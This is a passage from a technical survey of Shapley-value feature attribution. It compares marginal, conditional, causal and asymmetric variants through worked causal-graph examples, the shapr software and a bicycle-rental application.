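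Rozenfeld explains the match with the two-layer graph of real-world features and model inputs. Setting input X1 should leave X2 at its ordinary distribution. If we instead draw X2 from its distribution given x1, X2 responds to the intervention as if an arrow ran from X1 to X2. When we set X2 and draw X1 from its distribution given x2, the imagined arrow runs from X2 to X1. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional values are fundamentally flawed because they rest on treating correlation as causation, in both directions at once.

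The averaging result adds very little to this argument. With two features there are only two orders. The Shapley value is by definition the average of a feature's contributions in those orders, and each of Rozenfeld's graphs selects one order. The same identity holds for marginal values, where X1 contributes 0 in both orders and so averages 0, yet nobody would infer that marginal values assume arrows in both directions. The match also depends on dropping one order for each graph. Causal Shapley values, which keep both orders, give X1 a value of 4 if it causes X2 and 0 if X2 causes it, for an average of 2.

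Rozenfeld states without proof that the conclusion extends to any number of features. A version of this claim holds if each order of the features has its own graph, with an arrow from every feature to all later ones and no latent confounders. Crediting causes first on that graph gives the contributions for that order, so averaging over all the graphs gives the conditional Shapley values. With three features, the three arrows can be directed in eight ways, of which two form loops and six correspond to the six orders. But this too only restates the definition of the Shapley value, with a graph attached to each order.

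Rozenfeld's point about single coalitions is stronger. E[f(X) | x1] equals the effect of setting the real-world feature X̃1 if the whole association between the features comes from X̃1 affecting X̃2. For E[f(X) | x2], X̃2 would have to affect X̃1 instead. If the features are correlated and the linear model uses both, no acyclic graph can satisfy both conditions. However, Heskes and colleagues prove that conditional values do follow if the features influence each other.

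Rozenfeld is right to object when someone presents conditional values as the effects of changing real-world features. The objection does not apply to someone who only wants to infer something about the prediction from a known feature value. A doctor who learns that a patient is obese can reasonably expect a higher sleep-apnoea score, and a higher prediction from a model that uses that score, without believing that obesity causes sleep apnoea.

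### Conditional values as information

In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) defends conditional values as a way to identify which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data. Gnasso accepts that marginal values can be used to answer a different, legitimate question about interventions.

Gnasso's measure of importance covers the whole population rather than a single case. For each coalition, it takes the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the best guess from the known features. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the reduction in that gap among the features. In the two-feature example, if both features have variance 1, the predictions have variance 100. The best guess from X1 alone is 8·x1, which leaves an average squared gap of 36, while X2 determines the prediction exactly.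 X1 therefore reduces the gap by 64 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its importance is 32. The importance of X2 is 68. X1 has nonzero importance because it carries information about the prediction, even though overwriting that input would never change a prediction.

Conditional averages also avoid the impossible inputs that can distort marginal values. In the earlier driving example, the conditional values for an adult with a licence are 2/3 for age and 10/3 for the licence, whatever the value of k, the model's prediction for a child with a licence. If the model has no defined output for such a child, the marginal average does not exist. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) also describes this failure.

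This protection depends on how well the conditional distribution is estimated. A normal distribution fitted to age and licence data could produce a value halfway between having a licence and not having one. The empirical method combines the case's known values with the remaining values from nearby rows, and those combinations can also be impossible if the bandwidth is too large. Gnasso proves an upper bound on the error from assuming the wrong form of dependence, but the bound grows as the assumed form gets further from the true one.

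Gnasso also supplies confidence intervals for conditional values, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* had left to future work. In a simulation with 500 observations and five features, intervals meant to cover the true importance 95% of the time did so in 91% to 96% of runs, depending on the feature. But the features were independent, which made conditional and marginal values equal, so the simulation was a mild test of a method designed for dependent features.

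### Finding proxies for a protected attribute

Crediting unused features could help in checking for discrimination. A lender may exclude a protected attribute such as race but keep inputs that correlate with it. Marginal Shapley values for the excluded attribute are always zero, whereas conditional values can be non-zero.

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They then included BMI among the features to be explained. BMI received no credit under marginal Shapley values, but it did under conditional Shapley values, and the other features became less important.

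Raskutti and colleagues call a feature functionally null if the model's output never depends on it, and statistically null in the marginal sense if it is independent of the outcome or prediction in question. Demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires the protected attribute to be statistically null with respect to the prediction. Removing the attribute from the model only makes it functionally null. In the two-feature example, if X1 is a protected attribute, the model fails demographic parity even though X1 is functionally null.

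But an auditor can detect this failure without Shapley values. People with x1 = 1 have an average prediction of 8, compared with 0 for the population, and this difference is easier to interpret than an attribution of 4. The attribution also depends on which features the auditor lists. If the data contain a second copy of X1, each copy receives 8/3 (about 2.7), even though the model and the people are the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

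A conditional value for the protected attribute can indicate a problem, but it does not identify which of the model's inputs acts as a proxy for that attribute. To find the proxy, the auditor has to intervene on the inputs and see whether the gap between groups narrows, as Quantitative Input Influence does.

### "True to the model or true to the data"

Chen and colleagues proposed a widely cited compromise, supported by two experiments, in which users choose between marginal and conditional values according to their purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they credit only the inputs the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they account for the correlations between features.

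The first concerns applicants who want to know how to improve their chances of getting a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default (the scale on which logistic regression is linear) fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

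The design of this test also determines its result. Setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is again its marginal value. Chen and colleagues point out that ranking by marginal value picks the largest changes first. The test shows which entries on the form matter most to the model, but not what applicants should do, because a real change in one feature may change others, and applicants cannot control some features, such as age.

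The second experiment is more informative because its correct answer does not come from either definition. Chen and colleagues used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking at each position in the list.

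Much of this advantage seems to come from the Lasso. When Chen and colleagues switched to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, marginal values also recovered more of the genes. This worked about as well as switching to conditional values, but the Elastic Net took seconds to tune and fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For linear models, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the value function.

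The compromise has lasted better than the attempts to declare one version correct. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the choice as an ongoing debate, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it is usually pointless to ask which of two attributions is correct without stating the assumptions behind each. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) repeated the two slogans and calculated both versions for an income-prediction task. The terminology still causes mistakes, as when the same paper listed Aas and colleagues as supporters of the "interventional" version, although they argue for the conditional one.

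Conditional values describe how the model's predictions vary with the features, and they reflect correlations regardless of what causes them, so calling them "true to the data" can also suggest more than they provide. Suppose an unmeasured regulator controls two genes, and only the first affects the drug response. If the genes' activity is strongly correlated, both can rank high. That is useful for choosing which genes to test next, but suppressing the second gene would not change the response.

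## Four causal graphs for the same two features

Telling a cause from a mere correlate requires a causal graph of the real-world features. To show how much the graph matters, Heskes and colleagues take two features with a fixed joint distribution and explain their correlation in four ways:

- Chain, X1 → X2: X1 is the season, X2 is the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals.
- Fork, X2 → X1: X2 is now the season and X1 the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy.
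- Latent confounder, X1 ↔ X2: X1 is obesity, X2 is sleep apnoea, and the model predicts hours of sleep. An unmeasured genetic predisposition causes both conditions.
- Mutual influence, X1 ⇄ X2: the features and the prediction are the same as for the confounder, but obesity worsens sleep apnoea and sleep apnoea worsens obesity.

The letter that stands for season in the chain stands for temperature in the fork, and vice versa. One reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues apparently missed this and asked how temperature could affect season.

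The model is f = 10·x2 for all four graphs, and the case to explain is again x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, with a prediction of 20. Heskes and colleagues chose a model that ignores X1 to keep the formulas short. For hours of sleep, a realistic coefficient would be negative, which would reverse the signs of the attributions but not change the comparison between graphs.

### Setting one feature and averaging the other

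Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Then E[X2 | x1] = 0.8·x1 and E[X1 | x2] = 0.8·x2. Each of the four graphs can produce this distribution, so no amount of data on X1 and X2 alone could distinguish them. They differ in what happens when someone sets one of the features. In the equations below, U1, U2 and Z are independent background variables with mean 0.

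- Chain: X1 = U1 and X2 = 0.8·X1 + U2. The second equation stays in force under do(X1 = 1), so X2 averages 0.8. Under do(X2 = 2), the constant 2 replaces that equation, and X1 still averages 0.
- Fork: X2 = U2 and X1 = 0.8·X2 + U1. Setting X1 to 1 does nothing to X2, which still averages 0. Setting X2 to 2 raises the average of X1 to 1.6.
- Latent confounder: X1 = √0.8·Z + U1 and X2 = √0.8·Z + U2. Setting either feature cuts its connection with Z and leaves the other at its average of 0.
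- Mutual influence: the features take turns. X1 takes a new value equal to 0.8·X2 plus noise, then X2 takes a new value equal to 0.8·X1 plus noise, and so on until their joint distribution settles. If someone holds X1 at 1, every new value of X2 is 0.8 plus noise, so X2 averages 0.8. Holding X2 at 2 makes X1 average 1.6.

Heskes and colleagues derive the same averages from the do-calculus. One of its rules replaces an intervention with an observation, which gives E[X2 | do(x1)] = E[X2 | x1] for the chain. Another removes an intervention that does not affect the variable being averaged, which gives E[X1 | do(x2)] = E[X1].

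The result for mutual influence depends on the kind of feedback. It follows the theory in *Chain graph models and their causal interpretations* (Lauritzen and Richardson, 2002), in which the data come from the equilibrium of a dynamic process. In *Contribution to discussion of paper by Lauritzen and Richardson*, Green (2001) identified the central step as the link between replacing part of that process and ordinary conditioning in the equilibrium distribution. In the turn-taking process above, replacement and conditioning give the same answer.

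The average of X2 after setting X1 need not match its average among cases observed with the same X1 in other systems with the same two arrows. Suppose that X1 = 0.5·X2 + U1 and X2 = 0.5·X1 + U2 both hold at once, and that U1 and U2 each have variance 0.45. Solving the equations gives each feature a variance of 1 and the pair a correlation of 2 · 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, as before. But if X1 is set to 1, X2 now averages only 0.5. Among cases observed with X1 = 1, X2 averages 0.8 because some of them have a high X1 only as a result of a high X2. Two arrows and a joint distribution therefore do not determine the effect of an intervention. The figures for mutual influence in the rest of the comparison assume the turn-taking process.

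### The attributions for each graph

The causal value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], applies these interventions to the real-world features in S. In the two-feature example, only c = v({1}) varies. It equals ten times the average of X2 under do(X1 = 1), so it is 8 for the chain and mutual influence, and 0 for the fork and the confounder. As before, X1 receives c/2 and X2 receives the rest. Each cell below gives the attribution to X1, then to X2.

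| Graph | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, X1 → X2 | 0 and 20 | 4 and 16 | 4 and 16 |
| Fork, X2 → X1 | 0 and 20 | 4 and 16 | 0 and 20 |
| Latent confounder, X1 ↔ X2 | 0 and 20 | 4 and 16 | 0 and 20 |
| Mutual influence, X1 ⇄ X2 | 0 and 20 | 4 and 16 | 4 and 16 |

Kumar and colleagues use the term "indirect influence" debate for the disagreement over whether to credit an input that the model ignores. With causal values, X1 receives credit only if it affects X2. Season gets a share of the rental forecast, but temperature gets no share of the hotel forecast, because a change in temperature would not change when the holidays fall.

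The causal column matches one of the other two in every row, but only because the model ignores X1. Take f = 10·x1 + 10·x2 instead, which predicts 30 for the same case. Marginal Shapley values are now 10 and 20, and conditional ones are 6 and 24. The causal values differ for all four graphs:

| Graph | v({1}) | v({2}) | Causal value of X1 | Causal value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18 | 20 | 14 | 16 |
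| Fork | 10 | 36 | 2 | 28 |
| Latent confounder | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Mutual influence | 18 | 36 | 6 | 24 |

In the chain, X1 receives its own term of 10 plus half of the 8 that it contributes by raising X2. In the fork, setting X2 to 2 gives X1 an expected value of 1.6. Its actual value of 1 is lower, so X1 receives only 2, even though its own term is 10.

Two of the matches also hold in this second model, and Heskes and colleagues prove that they hold for any model and any number of features. Causal Shapley values equal marginal ones if common causes account for all the dependence between the features, and conditional ones if mutual influence of the equilibrium kind accounts for all of it. With a one-way arrow between features, causal Shapley values generally differ from those of both graph-free methods.

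### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can change the prediction through its own place in the model or by changing other features. Heskes and colleagues separate these two parts. Suppose feature i joins a coalition S, and let R be the features that are still missing. The contribution v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the sum of

direct effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

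indirect effect = E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) | do(x_S)]

The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when the value x_i replaces the varying X_i in the model's formula, while the missing features keep the distribution they had before the intervention on i. The indirect effect is the further change when the distribution of the missing features shifts in response to that intervention. The term common to both lines cancels when we add them. Averaging each effect over all feature orders gives a direct and an indirect Shapley value for every feature.

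For the chain and the model f = 10·x2, the calculation is:

| Order | X1 direct | X1 indirect | X2 direct | X2 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 first | 0 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| X2 first | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

All of the credit for X1 is indirect, because the model has no term for it.

For marginal Shapley values, the missing features follow p(x_R) regardless of which features are fixed. Both terms of the indirect effect therefore equal E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)], so the indirect effect is zero. Marginal values contain only the direct effect, E[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)] − E[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)].

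The marginal value can differ from the direct part of the causal value. In the table, the direct part for X2 is 16, but its marginal value is 20. They differ because, when the season comes first, it has already raised the expected temperature to 0.8, so the actual temperature of 2 is compared with 0.8 and contributes 12. An engineer who wants to know how the model responds to each input therefore cannot find out by calculating causal values and discarding the indirect part.

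We can split conditional values in the same way if we observe the features in the formula instead of setting them. X1 then has an "indirect effect" of 4 on all four graphs. The name is misleading for the fork and the confounder, where X1 has no effect on X2 and the 4 reflects only the statistical dependence between them.

With more features, the indirect part can also combine several paths. For example, season may affect rentals through both temperature and humidity, and the decomposition gives one figure for the two together. Another reviewer of the paper by Heskes and colleagues liked the decomposition but noted that it is not obvious how to extend it to separate paths.

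### Intervening on the real-world feature or on the input

In the same reviews, one reviewer wrongly thought it obvious from the definition of the do operator that intervening means using the marginal distribution, and could not see how causal Shapley values differed from marginal ones. On that reading, the indirect effect would always be zero. The reviewer who liked the decomposition explained that Janzing and colleagues arrive at the marginal distribution only because they separate real-world features from model inputs.

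The two-layer graph can in fact represent both methods. Neither Janzing and colleagues nor Heskes and colleagues carry out both interventions on it, but the missing derivation is short. Keep the graph as before, with each input Xj copying its real-world feature X̃j, and add whatever arrows and latent confounders connect the real-world features. Setting the inputs in S gives the marginal value function, as we have seen. Now set the real-world features in S instead:

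1. For each j in S, the constant xj replaces the rule that normally determines X̃j. This removes the arrows into X̃j, including those from other real-world features and latent confounders.
2. The other real-world features respond according to their own rules. Their new distribution is p(x̃_R | do(X̃_S = x_S)).
3. Every input still copies its feature, so the model receives x_S together with the changed values of the remaining features.
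4. The average output is

E[Y | do(X̃_S = x_S)] = Σ (over x_R) of f(x_S, x_R) · p(x̃_R = x_R | do(X̃_S = x_S)).

This is the causal value function. Marginal and causal Shapley values apply the same operator to the same graph, but marginal values apply it to X and causal values apply it to X̃. In the bicycle example, do(X1 = 1) changes the season entry in the database, and the average forecast stays at 0. Applying do(X̃1 = 1) changes the season itself, which changes the temperature. The program reads the new temperature, and the average forecast rises to 8.

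The two interventions give the same v(S) for every model if setting the real-world features in S leaves the distribution of the features outside S unchanged. This holds when latent confounders are the only links between the two groups. An arrow from a feature in S to one outside S usually makes the two values of v(S) differ, unless the model ignores everything that changes.

The two-layer graph also makes the split into direct and indirect effects easier to interpret. In the term that appears in both lines of the formula, Xi oddly takes the value xi in the model but not in the world. On the two-layer graph, this term is E[Y | do(X̃_S = x_S, Xi = xi)], which combines an intervention on the real-world features in S with one on the input for i. The direct effect comes from overwriting that one input, and the indirect effect comes from also changing the real-world feature behind it.

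Taufiq and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They define a general interventional value function and derive marginal values as its special case on the two-layer graph. They also note that Heskes and colleagues do not separate the layers. But they inaccurately describe Heskes and colleagues as estimating contributions to the true output, when the causal value function averages the model's prediction f(X).

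*cc-Shapley* (2026) considers features that are effects of the outcome. One is a suppressor, which helps the model only by correcting for irrelevant variation in another feature. Causal Shapley values give the suppressor a negative relevance. This is false as a claim about what causes the outcome, but it can still be correct about the prediction, since the model does use the suppressor. *FADO* (2026) reserves the term "causal attribution" for effects on the outcome, so readers need to check whether "causal" refers to the outcome or the prediction.

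### Should a root cause receive credit?

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values leave out root causes, such as genetic markers, that act mainly through other features, although people often give these causes much of the credit. They support this with norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on context.

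One example compares two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. Marginal values explain the rental forecast the same way on both days, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. In the two-feature example, changing x1 from 1 to −1 also leaves the marginal values at 0 and 20, while the causal values for the chain change from 4 and 16 to −4 and 24.

Norm theory supports comparing the temperature with what is usual for the season. It gives much less support to using interventions to do so, because in the chain conditional values make exactly the same comparison as causal values. With a latent confounder, sleep apnoea is more common among obese people whether or not obesity causes it, so the theory would seem to favour the conditional values of 4 and 16 over the causal values of 0 and 20. The case for the causal values must rest on the claim that an explanation should credit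 only causes. Heskes and colleagues call for user studies of how well their values match what people need.

Janzing and colleagues instead want to explain how an algorithm computes its result. They start from image classifiers that fail after changes too small for people to notice, and from legal and ethical questions about why an algorithm reached a decision. For these purposes, causal relations outside the computer do not matter. If the program never reads a genetic marker, the marker plays no part in the computation, however important it may be to the patient's health.

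Could interventions on the inputs still reveal causes in the world? Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied the change in a prediction when one input switches from 0 to 1 and the others keep their values. They warn that it generally reflects association: a model may predict more drownings when someone raises the entry for ice cream sales, although selling ice cream drowns nobody. They then prove that the average change is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome under four conditions:

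- There are no unobserved variables.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities.
- The data contain only the independences that the causal graph implies.

Even this favourable result supports the complaint about root causes. If season affects rentals only through temperature, season is not a direct cause, and the average change for the season entry is zero.

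The dispute is therefore largely about which question to ask, as the second reviewer of the 2020 paper by Heskes and colleagues also pointed out. Marginal values measure how the output depends on one input if we can change it without changing the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends them for debugging, and for causal reasoning if the features can be changed independently, which is usually possible for model inputs but often not for real-world features. Causal values measure how the output depends on a property of the person or thing, given that changing it also changes whatever it affects. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur recommends the interventional distribution to those who want to explain the causal process that generated the data. Bucur also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which made the broader claim that causal values are sensible and marginal ones are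 not.

The first reviewer remained unconvinced even after the authors clarified the difference from marginal values. Shapley methods leave features out to simulate how the model behaves without them, and the reviewer asked why that should involve intervening on the features that remain. The meta-review of the paper by Heskes and colleagues also identified this step as a central point of the discussion. The question is fair, because if a weather station fails and we know only the season, we get the best forecast by conditioning on the season, without imagining a change to it. Intervention becomes relevant when we want credit to reflect what a feature causes.

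Even then, a causal Shapley value differs from the effect of an intervention. Setting the season to x1 = 1 raises the average forecast by 8, but the season's attribution is only 4, because the Shapley value averages over both orders of fixing the features, and the season has no effect on the forecast when the temperature is fixed first. A city planner who wants to know how much the season changes the forecast should use v({1}) − v(∅) = 8, which requires the same causal graph but no averaging over orders.

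## Partial causal orders with confounded or interacting groups

Asymmetric Shapley values give the season this full effect of 8. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, obtained them by changing the orders in the average. In place of equal weights, they allow any weights w(π) that are not negative and add up to 1:

φi = Σ (over all orders π) of w(π) × [v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before i)]

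Asymmetric Shapley values incorporate causal knowledge by giving equal weight to every feature order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to other orders. They use a conditional value function.

In the two-feature example with the chain X1 → X2, only the order X1, X2 remains. X1 receives v({1}) − v(∅) = 8, and X2 receives the remaining 12.

### Which orders to keep

Asymmetric values satisfy all of Shapley's four properties except symmetry. Frye and colleagues consider this an advantage, because symmetry forces features that carry the same information to share the credit equally. In the earlier case of two features that are always equal, conditional values give each feature 1/4. If X1 causes X2, asymmetric values give X1 1/2 and X2 nothing, even if the model uses only X2. But the remaining three properties hold for any weights, so they no longer determine a unique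 attribution, and the user's causal knowledge has to determine the choice.

That knowledge can be very incomplete. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, and left the order within each group free. This keeps one in every 495 possible orders. They averaged the attributions over many people to measure how much each feature adds to the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric value includes credit for this.

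The opposite rule, effects before causes, gives attributions of 0 and 20 in the chain. Frye and colleagues use a variant of it to look for discrimination. In their example, gender may legitimately affect college admissions only through the department an applicant chooses. They therefore put the department first, so the attribution to gender measures only what gender adds once the department is known.

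Dropping orders can also greatly reduce computation. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study distributions in which one feature causes all the others, which have no other links between them. Exact conditional Shapley values are then intractable even for some models that depend on a single feature. Asymmetric values, however, take polynomial time for any family of models, such as decision trees, whose Shapley values take polynomial time when features are independent. This is because the common cause always comes first, and the other features are independent once it is known. They caution that the arrows in a network fitted to a distribution need not be causal, so the network's order may have no causal meaning.

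*cc-Shapley* raises a different objection, about features that are effects of the outcome. Suppose an infection causes fever, fever causes sweating, and a model predicts infection from fever alone. Sweating receives no attribution because fever comes before it in the causal order. In the rental example, season receives 8 even though that model ignores it too. *cc-Shapley* calls this inconsistent, since both features are linked to the outcome through one other feature. But the difference seems right for explaining a prediction, because changing the season changes the temperature, which the rental model uses, while changing how much someone sweats doesn't change their fever.

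Heskes and colleagues point out that the choice of orders is separate from the choice between observing and intervening. We can combine asymmetric orders with either value function. For f = 10·x2 and the four graphs of the previous section, the attributions to X1 and X2 are:

| Graph | Asymmetric, conditional v(S) | Asymmetric, causal v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X1 → X2 | 8 and 12 | 8 and 12 |
| Fork, X2 → X1 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 20 |
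| Latent confounder, X1 ↔ X2 | 4 and 16 | 0 and 20 |
| Mutual influence, X1 ⇄ X2 | 4 and 16 | 4 and 16 |

The third row shows that an order alone cannot express confounding. If a hidden predisposition causes both obesity and sleep apnoea, neither comes first, so both orders remain, and the conditional average credits obesity as if it affected sleep apnoea.

### A causal link of zero strength

Asymmetric values can also change even if the data and the model stay the same. Heskes and colleagues show this with the XOR function, which equals 1 if two binary features differ and 0 if they are the same. Let X1 and X2 be independent and each equal 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The average prediction is 1/2 and doesn't change when we learn the value of one feature. For a case with prediction 1, whichever feature comes first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1/2, so each feature's Shapley value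 is 1/4.

Adding an arrow of strength zero from X1 to X2 does not change the joint distribution or the result of any intervention. But it leaves X1, X2 as the only order, and the attributions change to 0 and 1/2.

To see what happens with a real but weak effect, Heskes and colleagues let the two features agree with probability (1 + ε)/2 and explain the case x1 = x2 = 0, whose prediction is 0. The average prediction is (1 − ε)/2. On the chain X1 → X2, the attributions are

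causal: φ1 = −1/4, φ2 = ε/2 − 1/4

asymmetric: φ1 = 0, φ2 = ε/2 − 1/2

As ε shrinks to zero, both causal values approach −1/4, their value when there is no arrow. The asymmetric values approach 0 and −1/2. Heskes and colleagues found the same gap in simulations where they trained 100 neural networks, on 100 data points each, for every strength they tried.

The jump occurs only if the features interact in the model. If f is a sum of separate terms and the features are independent, a feature contributes the same amount in every order. In the two-feature example, replacing 0.8 with a smaller number r gives the season a value of 10·r, which falls smoothly to zero as r does. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) overlooks this condition when it treats the symmetric and asymmetric versions of marginal Shapley values as identical. XOR is a counterexample, because with independent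 features the marginal values are also 1/4 and 1/4 over both orders, and 0 and 1/2 over a single order.

Interactions are common in neural networks and tree ensembles, and people often put features like age first without checking how strongly they affect the other features. An order chosen for convenience can then move credit between features that hardly affect each other. Heskes and colleagues therefore consider symmetric causal values safer when the graph may be wrong. They accept that asymmetric values may suit a clear sequence of events, where people tend to credit the first cause.

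Asymmetric values also avoid some impossible inputs, an argument for them that Heskes and colleagues do not discuss. Symmetric causal values need v({2}), the average prediction when someone sets the temperature and the season stays random. With real data, this pairs a midsummer temperature with winter dates, so the model has to predict rentals for days that never occur. Marginal values have the same problem. Asymmetric values never fix an effect while its known cause is missing, so these particular combinations do not arise.

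### Ordered groups

Distinguishing a common cause from mutual influence takes one more piece of information. Heskes and colleagues obtain it with a causal chain graph, the kind of graph that Lauritzen and Richardson studied. The user puts the features into groups and arranges the groups in a causal order. Arrows run only from earlier groups to later ones. For each group with more than one member, the user then states why its members are still correlated once the earlier groups are known:

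- Confounded: a hidden common cause links the members. Setting one of them leaves the others unchanged.
- Interacting: the members influence each other until they reach an equilibrium. Setting one of them changes the others exactly as much as observing that value would.

This asks for far less than a full graph, but it assumes that no latent confounder links features in different groups.

Let τ be a group, τS its members in the coalition S, τR its missing members, and pa(τ) its parents, meaning the features in earlier groups with arrows into τ. Heskes and colleagues prove that

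p(x_R | do(x_S)) = Π (over confounded τ) of p(x_τR | x_pa(τ)) × Π (over interacting τ) of p(x_τR | x_pa(τ), x_τS)

Each parent has its fixed value or, if it is missing, its value in x_R. The right-hand side contains no do-operator, so we can estimate all of it from data.

Suppose season comes first, and temperature and humidity form the second group. If someone sets the temperature, the formula gives p(season) · p(humidity | season) for a confounded group and p(season) · p(humidity | season, temperature) for an interacting one. Season keeps its ordinary distribution in both cases because it comes before temperature.

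The proof uses all three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, and the graph determines when each rule applies. Rule 1 drops an observed variable that adds no information about the target. Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation, and rule 3 removes an intervention that does not affect the target. The earlier averages for the four graphs came from rules 2 and 3.

1. Write the distribution of the missing features as a product with one factor per group, each conditional on all earlier groups. Rule 1 removes earlier groups that are not parents.
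2. In the factor for τ, rule 3 removes interventions on later groups, because effects do not change their causes. It also removes interventions on earlier features that act on τ only through its parents.
3. Rule 2 replaces interventions on the parents with observations. This step relies on the absence of latent confounders between groups.
4. Only the interventions on members of τ itself remain. In a confounded group, rule 3 removes them. In an interacting group, rule 2 replaces them with observations.

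### One group containing every feature

If all features form a single group, the group has no parents and the formula has one factor. For a confounded group, that factor is p(x_R), so v(S) is the marginal value function. For an interacting group, it is p(x_R | x_S), so v(S) is the conditional value function. The comparison of four graphs relied on these two general results.

The first result matches the one from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's two-layer graph, but for a different reason. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs, which cannot affect any real-world feature. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real-world features themselves. The missing features keep their distribution only because the user has assumed that no feature affects another. If we later learn that season affects temperature, the result from the two-layer graph still holds, but treating the features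 as a single confounded group was a mistake and the causal values must change.

A third special case recovers Frye and colleagues' method. In any order that respects the groups, each coalition consists of some complete earlier groups and perhaps part of the next one, so no effect in a later group is fixed while a cause in an earlier group is missing. If every group is interacting, intervening on such a coalition is therefore the same as observing it, and asymmetric causal values equal asymmetric conditional values. The two differ only if a confounded group is partly known.

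### Drawing the missing features

The formula leads directly to a sampling procedure. To estimate v(S), Heskes and colleagues repeat the following steps many times:

1. Go through the groups in causal order.
2. In a confounded group, draw the missing members given the values of the parents, whether fixed or already drawn.
3. In an interacting group, draw them given the parents and the group's own fixed members.
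4. Run the model on the fixed and drawn values together.

The estimate is the average of the model's outputs.

Their pseudocode differs from their theorem for confounded groups. It draws each missing feature separately, with a comment that the features "can be drawn independently", whereas the theorem's formula correctly uses the joint distribution p(x_τR | x_pa(τ)).

The earlier graph in which X1, X2 and X3 each copy a hidden Z shows how much this can matter. In that graph, X2 and X3 both equal 1 with probability 0.41, compared with 0.25 if we draw them separately. For the model f = x2·x3 and a case where all three features equal 1, the average prediction is 0.41. Setting X1 does not change this average, so v({1}) = 0.41 and X1 correctly receives nothing.

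Separate draws give v({1}) = 0.25. If v(∅) is still the average prediction, X1 contributes −0.16 in the third of the orders where it comes first. Its attribution is therefore about −0.05, although it is not in the model and affects no other feature. Drawing separately for the empty coalition as well would remove this error, but the attributions would then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.59. Linear models are unaffected, because the average of a sum depends only on each feature's own average.

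The R package shapr, which now includes causal and asymmetric Shapley values, avoids this problem because its code follows the theorem rather than the pseudocode. In Olsen's source file *asymmetric and causal Shapley*, the code draws all the missing members of a group in one step. When a group has no parents, it takes their values from the same row of the training data, which, according to a code comment, preserves the dependence between them. For normal distributions, the code in Jullum and Olsen's *approach gaussian* draws them jointly, using their part of the covariance matrix.

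The shapr package has settings for the two choices discussed above. One controls whether shapr keeps all orders, another lists the groups in causal order, and a third marks each group as confounded or not. By default, shapr uses no causal information and computes conditional Shapley values. Olsen explains in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* that Heskes and colleagues' code could only use normal distributions, whereas shapr accepts any of its sampling methods.

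Its built-in quality score is the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated v(S). Jullum and colleagues recommend it for ranking estimators, with lower scores being better. Among all functions of the known features, the conditional expectation minimises this gap, so exact conditional values would score best whatever the causal graph. The score can therefore help to choose between estimators of conditional values, but not between value functions. On the bicycle data, using normal distributions, Olsen obtained about 1.10 million for conditional values, 1.15 million for causal values and 1.40 million for marginal values.

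### Bicycle rentals on two days

Heskes and colleagues applied their method to daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained XGBoost, a tree-ensemble method, for 100 rounds on a random 80% of the days and explained predictions for the rest. The seven features formed three groups:

| Group | Features | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trend (days since January 2011) | Single feature |
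| 2 | Cosine and sine of the time of year | Confounded |
| 3 | Temperature, feeling temperature, wind speed, humidity | Interacting |

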